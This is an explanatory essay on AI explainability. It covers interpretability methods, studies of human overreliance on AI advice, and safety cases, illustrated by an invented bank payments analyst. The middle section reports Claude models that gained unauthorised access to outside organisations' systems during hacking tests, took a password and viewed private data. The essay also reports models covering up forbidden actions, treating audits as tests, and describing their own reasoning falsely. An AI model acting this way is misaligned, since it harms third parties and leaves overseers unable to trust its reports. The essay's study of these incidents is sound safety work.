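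With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so software can calculate each contribution. It then removes the unimportant features. People label the remaining features and group those that seem to have the same function.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A shortcut that skips Texas operates alongside this route. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. It named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with ones for California. This is good evidence for the Texas step, because a random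 disturbance would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

### A sum the model describes wrongly

The same method shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond to rough sizes and others to last digits, and the graph shows them working in parallel:

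| Route | Main step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The last-digit step works like a memorised table, which many people also use. But people who learned addition at school don't usually estimate the total separately and then combine the estimate with the last digit.

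The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the different wording hadn't made the model switch to the school method. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while a separate process adjusts its weights until its sums come out right.

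The last-digit feature is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which supports their reading of the feature.

The model's account of its sum is false as an explanation, but it still justifies the answer, because anyone can follow the school method and confirm that the sum is 95. That is enough for an operator who only needs a correct sum. But suppose the bank's assistant recommends dismissing an alert because the file roughly resembles others that people dismissed, and then says it carefully compared the invoice, contract and account. The analyst may skip those checks, believing the assistant has done them.

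### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, not a measure of fidelity. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even in these, their discoveries cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Most of the prompts in those examples were a line or two long, whereas a customer's file at the bank could run to dozens of pages. Their medical example was also a textbook case with a clear-cut diagnosis.

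Each graph also requires a skilled person to examine and label the features, group them by hand and run follow-up experiments, using an interface that the researchers admit takes some time to master. The grouping is subjective, and the simplified diagrams leave out information from the full graphs.

If a concept is missing from a graph, the model may still have used it. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the planned rhyme before it began the line in only about half of the poems. In the other poems, either the replacement model lacked the right features or the model didn't plan. Similarly, a graph without a node for the colleague's note wouldn't show that the note had no effect.

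The graphs also leave out some of what attention does. In an experiment on opposites, the model seemed to get from "small" to "large" partly by changing which earlier words it attended to, and the graph couldn't show this step. This may be the worst gap for the analyst, who wants to know whether the assistant attended to the note or to the invoice.

Successful interventions prove less than they seem to. In the poetry experiments, planting a chosen rhyme word made the model end its line with that word in only 70% of cases. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. An intervention that strong shows what the network can do, but is weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary use. Some agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the software holds the earlier layers at fixed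 values, so they can't respond in a way the graph didn't predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

### Turning activations into sentences

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes in activations and a question about them and answers in words, which an operator would find easier to use than a diagram. Anthropic published work on these oracles in December 2025, which RSS Parrot summarises as training models to answer questions about their own activations. Developers can train an oracle on questions whose answers they know, such as whether the text that produced the activations contained an approving note. Good results on those questions don't guarantee a good answer when the analyst asks something nobody knows, such as whether the note mattered.

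To check that an oracle is reading the activations and not just guessing, testers can add a known direction to the activations and see whether the oracle's answer changes. Lindsey's experiments with planted "thoughts" tested a model's reports about itself in a similar way. This only tests the oracle's reading, so testers still have to steer the assistant to find out whether what the oracle reports affected the recommendation.

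A *natural language autoencoder* uses one network to describe the activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description alone, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must carry most of the information. It could still contain an invented detail that hardly affects the rebuilding. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that a tool that puts activations into words can hallucinate the thinking people want to monitor. A tester can check a detail by deleting it from the description, rebuilding the activations and putting them back into the model. If deleting the colleague's approval from the description leaves the recommendation unchanged, that detail was either invented or unimportant.

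In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues described a "J-space" of representations that a model can put into words. Researchers can test this claim by swapping one of these representations for another, which should change what the model says. Asking the model can't reveal a representation it is unable to put into words, so detecting its influence would require a probe or an autoencoder.

The fluent sentences these tools produce would suit the analyst's screen, but as with language models that reword SHAP values, a reader can't tell an accurate sentence from an invented one. The reader also has no short list of numbers, like the SHAP values, to check the sentence against.

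### The laboratories change their aims

Interpretability researchers once hoped to understand whole models. According to Astral Codex Ten, their methods had early successes on very small networks but struggled on real language models in 2024 and 2025, and sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler tools at practical jobs such as lie detection. Longterm Wiki reports that Google DeepMind's team published negative results for practical uses of the features and gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Wiblin, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully and now hoped for partial understanding that people would combine with other safety methods.

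On 1 December 2025 the team formally announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on *proxy tasks*, tests that stand in for a safety goal. It recommended that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought, and invent new ones only when those fail.

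The motivating example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) came from Anthropic, where researchers had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its awareness of being tested. This shows how the model behaves when it is less likely to recognise a test. Nanda drew on the fact that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

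One main reason to examine a model's activations is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. The other main reason is that AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why.

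Researchers haven't dropped their older tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June calls sparse autoencoders valuable and describes a new version. Some researchers also think the pessimism went too far. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, claimed that the units of large language models are much easier to understand than people had thought. In a preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the items examined had one main function. Some people at OpenAI called this result historic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but overstated, and warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 1.7%.

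Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each part usually does doesn't explain why a model recommended dismissing an alert, because that depends on how thousands of parts interacted. yogesh criticises the pragmatic approach, arguing that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measured result. That may be a fair demand of safety research, but an operator couldn't read a complete account before her deadline. She would gain more from a rough signal that somebody had tested on cases like hers.

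### Investigating an attack after the fact

Anthropic's investigation of attacks by its own models is one of the first real cases that its interpretability team has examined. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Among other things, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

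Investigators found the incidents by searching text. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, which Anthropic disclosed in July. The scan missed some transcripts with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Nobody could draw an attribution graph for every answer in a collection that large, so for now internal evidence can only help with cases that somebody has already found.

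It was hard to establish what the models had taken their targets to be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems besides the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

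The January incident shows how much transcripts and questioning can reveal. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its intended target, then tried and failed eight times to leave the exercise. It then found an outside organisation's machine, took a password from a file, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the target might be an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it called the machine a target built for the exercise 79% of the time and a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. It never said that the organisation was probably unrelated.

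This evidence suggests a mistake rather than a knowing attack. The eight attempts to leave support this reading because they are actions rather than descriptions. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the other three. But the 1% figure covers only what the model wrote, and its later answers are after-the-fact explanations, so the model may still have represented the target as real without writing that it was.

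Activations can help with this gap. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and lists this as one of the assessments the team has invested in. Investigators could run a probe for "this system belongs to a real outsider" on each step of the attack. A high score throughout would suggest that the model had represented the risk far more often than it wrote about it, while a low score would support the explanation that it made an honest mistake. Anthropic has already found signs in Mythos 5.2's activations, but not in its writing, that the model treated audits as tests.

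Such a probe would leave some doubt whatever its result. Investigators would have to build it from other cases where they knew a model had recognised a real target, and it might miss the form the concept took in January. A high score also wouldn't show that the model had deliberately ignored the risk. To learn whether the representation affected the model's choices, investigators would have to strengthen the representation and see whether the model stopped. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

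### Whether it reaches the operator in time

The January attack came to light about seven months after it happened. Specialists are still the main users of evidence from activations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it assigned Goodfire to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. That work may make the next model safer, but it won't help anyone decide whether to stop a payment today.

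Banks have begun to look at these methods for their own systems. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast from October, features two Barclays researchers who have developed a way to monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability. This monitoring would best suit a bank's risk staff, who watch many outputs and can change or withdraw a system. Whether it also helps someone handling a single alert depends on how quickly the result arrives and how often it is right.

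A probe adds very little delay. On a layer with 4,096 units, it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model needs billions, so the bank could display a warning as soon as the assistant finished its recommendation. An activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder takes longer because it has to run another language model, but it might still take only seconds. An attribution graph needs a person to interpret it, so it is realistic only for a disputed case, perhaps after the importer has sued.

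Accuracy is harder. Suppose the assistant relies improperly on a colleague's opinion in 20 of every 1,000 recommendations, and a probe catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. The probe will raise 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its warnings will be right. The analyst should respond to a warning by opening the invoice herself rather than reversing the recommendation on the warning alone. If the bank doesn't tell her how often the warnings are wrong, she may reverse too many recommendations at first and then learn to ignore the warnings.

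The bank also needs access to the activations, which it has if it runs an open model on its own computers. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally don't give customers the activations, so a bank using one of these models would have to rely on whatever warnings the provider chose to build and share.

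## What operators do with explanations

Even an accurate, timely explanation is useful only if it helps the operator make better decisions. It should lead the payments analyst to accept more of her assistant's correct recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong output that she could have rejected.

Counting how often the analyst agrees with the assistant is easier, but it can be misleading. In the invented counts below, the assistant makes 100 recommendations to confirm or dismiss an alert, and 80 are right. The analyst decides correctly when she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

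| Invented example | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| Persuasive explanation | 66 | 14 | 80 | 72 |
| Explanation that helps her check | 65 | 3 | 68 | 82 |

With the persuasive explanation, the operator accepts 80 of the assistant's recommendations instead of 68, but six of the extra twelve are right and six are wrong, so her decisions are no better overall. With the explanation that helps her check, she still accepts 68 but makes ten more right decisions. A supplier that measured only agreement would choose the persuasive explanation.

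The assistant alone would have been right 80 times, so in the first two rows the bank would make fewer mistakes if it followed every recommendation without the analyst. Her judgement improves on the assistant's only in the last row.

### Seeing how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do best with a model they can read directly, as they should if fidelity were enough. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model, which was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The two-fact and eight-fact versions predicted the same price for almost every flat, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

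People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output, so the explanation passed Zerilli's test. But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model with its weights hidden. On ordinary flats they would have done better to follow it, since its estimates were more accurate than theirs.

The experiment also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. For a less unusual flat, with two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's price.

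Participants should have been able to spot the mistake from the weight for bathrooms, but they may have had so much to read that they didn't notice the odd combination. In the last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a note saying that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. This fact about the flat helped them even though they already had a complete account of the model.

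The participants were members of the public, and in the first two experiments they received a fixed fee however well they did. Experts with more at stake might use explanations better. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the study in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

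Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Heatmaps may have helped a little, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of seven, and even a gain of seven would not have made up for the 11.3-point drop.

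The heatmaps here seem to have been faithful to the models, though heatmaps aren't always. Those for the biased models highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but a coloured patch over a bone is harder to interpret. A doctor who realises that the model is responding to age still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia.

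Heatmaps also added little in a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) counts among its more reliable studies. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap, but the last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

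### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have improved their results, whether or not it helped them think.

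Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted words picked out by LIME. Participants earned money for each correct answer and a bonus for high scores, which on the review tasks they couldn't get just by copying the AI.

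On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Adding highlights gave 88%, not a significant change. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the invented table. On book reviews, these explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

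The LSAT questions are the closest to the analyst's situation because their explanations were written arguments. One researcher condensed a textbook's explanation of each right answer to at most two sentences, then argued for each wrong answer just as concisely and in the same tone. Participants therefore got a sensible-sounding argument whatever the AI had chosen, and the analyst's assistant could produce one for whatever it recommends.

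These arguments made people no more accurate overall than showing them the AI's confidence alone did. Today's language models can write longer arguments that refer to details in the file, and these might help the analyst more or mislead her more. An argument might help if it directed her to evidence she could check, but she could learn little from its fluency about whether the recommendation was right.

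Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Participants liked some of these explanations more than the effect on their accuracy justified. On the LSAT questions, 63% of people who saw arguments that adapted to the AI's confidence rated its assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. The bank's analysts could also say they find explanations helpful even if the explanations don't make their decisions more accurate.

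The choice of test cases can also make an explanation look more helpful than it is. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In the invented table, a test like that would cover only the 80 right recommendations, so the persuasive explanation would raise the number of right decisions from 60 to 66 and look like an improvement.

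### What many experiments show together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports effects as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Neither providing explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

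Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an experienced analyst will get more from her AI assistant than a trainee will, although the trainee may want explanations more.

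An average over such different experiments can hide explanations that work well under particular conditions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for such conditions in the same experiments. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, from 148 results). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate comes from only 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero.

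People may need feedback to learn when an explanation accompanies a mistake. But Berger and colleagues warn that their finding is only a correlation, since none of the experiments measured the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants. Bansal's participants got feedback after every answer and did just as well without explanations.

The analyst gets little feedback of this kind in her ordinary work. She may learn only months later, if ever, whether a payment she allowed was money laundering, and late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. The bank could let her practise on old alerts whose outcomes it knows, using the same kind of explanations she will see at work.

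### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from it. If an explanation is as hard to use as doing the task without help, they have little reason to use it. This account differs from the view that overreliance comes from biases people can't avoid.

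Suppose the analyst believes that one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and that accepting a wrong one would mean an hour of extra work later. Assume also that a check would catch the mistake. Each recommendation she accepts without checking then adds an average of 60 × 1/20 = 3 minutes of later work. If it takes ten minutes to find and read the invoice, she saves time by not checking. But if the explanation links to the line of the invoice that shows the amount, she can check it in one minute, so checking saves her time. The bank may lose far more than an hour's work from a missed case, but that won't change her calculation unless the bank gives her the time or a reward for checking.

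In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Their overreliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money they could earn. In some conditions, explanations reduced overreliance. Mazes are unusually well suited to checking an AI's answer, because anyone can follow a complete route and see whether it hits a wall. The analyst can't verify a company's honesty this way, although she can verify particular claims about the company.

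The argument also helps explain the disappointing results. Bansal's participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlights could save them little time. A reader who stopped at a highlighted positive sentence could also miss a negative ending. The weights in the flat-price model didn't show what a flat had sold for, and a heatmap doesn't show whether a patient has pneumonia.

Another way to reduce overreliance is to design the screen so that people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are interface features that prompt analytical thinking. For example, the bank could ask the analyst for her own decision before showing her the assistant's. In the experiment, these features reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations alone did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed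 better with it. The features helped most among people who enjoy demanding thinking, so they may do less for the operators who most need them.

Something similar happened in the third flat-price experiment, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate every price before seeing the model. Participants who were then shown the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the unusual flats while they had less to read, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

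Making answers easier to check and making operators think before they accept them both depend on the operator being able to find out whether the answer is right. If the bank makes the analyst wait 30 seconds before she accepts a recommendation, she can use the time to open the invoice. Without an invoice or any other evidence, she can only think harder about the same facts. She might also become more reluctant to accept any recommendation, which would reduce overreliance but also make her reject some that are correct. When the bank tests a new screen, it should therefore count both the wrong recommendations she accepts and the correct ones she rejects.

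Some explanations help an operator check an alert more than others. If the explanation is "There would have been no alert if the customer had paid this payee before", she can look up the customer's past payments. "New payee: 0.4" refers to the same fact, but she first has to work out what the number means.

### Air traffic controllers

Some operators have much less time than the analyst. An air traffic controller must keep moving aircraft apart, and time spent on an explanation about one aircraft takes attention away from the others.

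Air traffic controllers haven't always welcomed explanations. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier projects, including two in which controllers preferred a system that gave only its solution. In another, controllers saw the factors behind predicted take-off delays charted by SHAP, LIME and a similar tool. They complained that none of the three tools showed how those factors mattered to their work. The MAHALO project varied how much the system revealed about its advice and how closely the advice matched a controller's own way of working. Only the closeness of the match had a clear effect.

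Fennedy and colleagues then interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, in sessions of two hours or more. They described a busy sector in which an AI detects two aircraft on conflicting paths and suggests turning one and changing the other's altitude. For each of 11 situations, they asked whether the controllers would need an explanation. These are some of the answers:

| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation (of 8) |
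|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI's solution | 6 |
| Understanding why it treated two similar conflicts differently | 6 |
| Disagreeing with its advice | 4 |
| Agreeing with its advice | 0, though one wanted it available on request |

The controllers most often needed explanations when they had to justify a decision to someone else. Yet they ranked reports and conversations with supervisors as the least important of the 11 situations and safety as the most important, though with only eight people the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. Some controllers wanted their own point of view in the report, and two noted that "AI could write it in a way that protects me", but an explanation written to protect the controller may leave out the real reasons for the decision.

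Controllers differed most on how useful explanations are when they disagree with the AI. One saw no need for an explanation after rejecting the advice, while another thought it could completely change the decision, for instance by revealing something the controller had missed. When controllers agree with the AI, they understandably don't want to spend time on its reasons, but if both have overlooked the same aircraft, skipping the explanation means losing a chance to notice the mistake.

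During live work, the controllers wanted short explanations they could turn on and off. One suggested a "Why?" button that would show a line of text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar. Another said keywords would be enough, such as which aircraft should take which heading. One would want the explanation at least two or three minutes before the system raised a conflict alert. After the event, the controllers wanted much more detail, with pictures of the traffic and explanations attached to the radar replay.

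*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* describes a design that would meet some of these wishes. The design is for an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off at a single-runway airport. Each change to the order comes with a text explanation at several levels of detail, and the controller opens as many levels as she wants.

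These wishes are a good starting point for a design, but they came from interviews about an imagined system. Bansal's participants valued explanations that did not make them more accurate, so a "Why?" button would need testing with a system whose advice is sometimes wrong.

### Pilots in an emergency

A pilot choosing where to divert after something goes wrong may have more time than a controller, but has to fly the aircraft while deciding. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues at Airbus, proposes designing explanations around the questions pilots would ask. In its example, a system offers Bordeaux, Toulouse and Agen as diversion airports. The pilot asks why Bordeaux is a better choice than Toulouse and learns that it would save fuel. The pilot chooses the comparison by naming Toulouse, whereas the designers of a SHAP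 display normally choose it in advance.

The German Aerospace Center has built a system for the same task and shown it to pilots. Würfel and Flemisch (2024) report in *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* that pilots worried in early interviews that they might not understand the AI's results, or that interpreting them would take too much effort. The developers chose to display selected information from the AI's calculations rather than explain the algorithm. The crew combine this information with what they already know to work out why an airport got its rating.

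Seven airline pilots tried the system in five emergencies in an Airbus A321 simulator. They said that it helped them choose an airport and that they could generally understand its information, but they misread some of the symbols. Small green and red arrows showed whether a factor was more or less important to the AI, but some pilots thought they showed how conditions would change. Some also took red to mean "outside the permitted limits", which might lead them to reject a usable airport, while others thought it meant only that the AI considered a value bad. The arrows and colours could have misled the crew even if they matched the AI's calculations exactly.

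The pilots asked for more information about what would happen next, such as how much fuel they would have left on approach and whether they would still have a "Plan B" once they got there. Chen and colleagues put such predictions at the third level of their scale. A crew could also use them to judge the recommendation, by comparing the predicted fuel with what they needed. Würfel and Flemisch had not yet measured whether crews made better decisions with the system than without it, but planned to in later experiments.

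## From explained decisions to assurance

The pilots in the German simulator dealt with five emergencies. Even if they had chosen the best airport every time, an airline would still need to know how the system behaves in emergencies that nobody simulated. Explanations are limited in a similar way, because each one covers a single output and assurance has to cover every output in the conditions of use, including rare conditions and ones that change after testing. Anyone who uses explanations for assurance therefore has to argue that the decisions people have examined are a good guide to the rest.

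### What 300 faultless decisions show

Suppose the bank picks 300 of its assistant's recommendations at random, and senior investigators check each one and find nothing wrong. If the assistant makes faulty recommendations at a rate p, the chance of picking 300 good ones is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

At a fault rate of 1%, the probability that all 300 decisions are clean is 0.049, and at higher rates it is lower. A clean sample therefore lets the bank say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. A single fault among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. With n clean decisions the limit is roughly 3/n, so the bank would need about 30,000 clean decisions to lower it to one in 10,000.

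If the assistant handles 50,000 alerts a year, a limit of 1% means there could be up to 500 faulty recommendations. The real number may be much smaller, but this sample can't show that.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If the 300 recommendations concern only 30 customers, the effective sample may be closer to 30 cases, for which the limit is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the investigators recognise every fault. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 2%.

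The limit also applies only to the conditions the bank sampled, and only on average. Suppose one alert in 1,000 concerns a charity sending money to a war zone, and the assistant gets all of these wrong. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The bank would then report a fault rate below 1%, which might well be true, while the assistant mishandled about 50 charity payments a year. A separate test on charities would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to run it. The result also goes out of date when money launderers learn which payments get through, or when the provider replaces the model behind the assistant.

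Explanations can make the same 300 decisions more informative. If they show that the assistant followed a colleague's note in 40 cases, the bank has found a weakness even though all 40 recommendations were right, and it can then test the assistant on files in which the note is wrong. But 300 sensible explanations wouldn't show that the assistant will have sensible reasons when it handles a charity's file.

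If people can read a model directly, the bank can sometimes do without sampling. Suppose the amount has its own curve in a generalised additive model and appears in no other term. If that curve never falls, a larger amount can't lower any payment's score. Testing a sample couldn't establish this for the payments left untested.

### What an explanation leaves out

An explanation may also be wrong about the one decision it covers. Post-hoc explanations can misrepresent how the model reached a decision, and different tests of their fidelity give conflicting results. Even a faithful explanation can omit a cause outside the model, such as the separate braking system that stopped the car in the CW-Net test.

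An explanation also doesn't show whether anyone intended the behaviour it describes. For example, an accurate explanation might reveal that the assistant recommends dismissal more readily for long-standing customers. The bank may have chosen this as a policy, or the assistant may have learned it from years of analysts' decisions that the bank was hoping to improve on. The explanation would be the same in both cases. To judge whether the behaviour is a fault, the bank needs a requirement, written before it looks at the results, that states how the assistant should treat long-standing customers. Such requirements are harder to write for a language model than for a risk score, because people use language models for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

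### How a safety case is built

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case starts with a main claim about a system and its use, which is broken into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. It also includes the reasons why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those are enough to support the main one.

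The bank's main claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for advising analysts on payment alerts at their present caseload. It could divide the claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What explanations could add |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives bad advice on fewer than 1% of alerts | A sample of past alerts with known outcomes | Faults behind advice that happened to be right |
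| Analysts reject most of the bad advice | Trials with planted mistakes | Pointers to evidence an analyst can check |
| The bank notices when conditions change | Monitoring of alerts and outcomes | A shift in the main reasons for alerts |
| The bank can find the cause of a failure | Stored records and rehearsed investigations | A reconstruction of what happened |

If the assistant gives bad advice on 1% of alerts and analysts reject 60% of it, then bad advice leads to a wrong decision on 0.4% of alerts, or 200 out of 50,000. The bank has to decide whether 200 is acceptable, which is a judgement about money laundering rather than AI. A critic could accept both percentages and still reject the argument, perhaps because the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones, or the analysts in the trial had more time than they would in normal work.

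Explanations help in every row, but they aren't the main evidence in any. They can also make the second claim false. Bansal's participants agreed with wrong answers more often when they saw arguments for those answers, so the bank would have to run its trial with the same explanations that analysts will see at work.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four categories. A developer might argue that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The bank can make more modest versions of the first three arguments, namely that the assistant can't release a payment itself, that an analyst reviews its advice, and that tests suggest the advice is usually sound.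 Evidence about why a system behaves as it does matters most for trustworthiness, because limits on what a system can do work regardless of its reasons.

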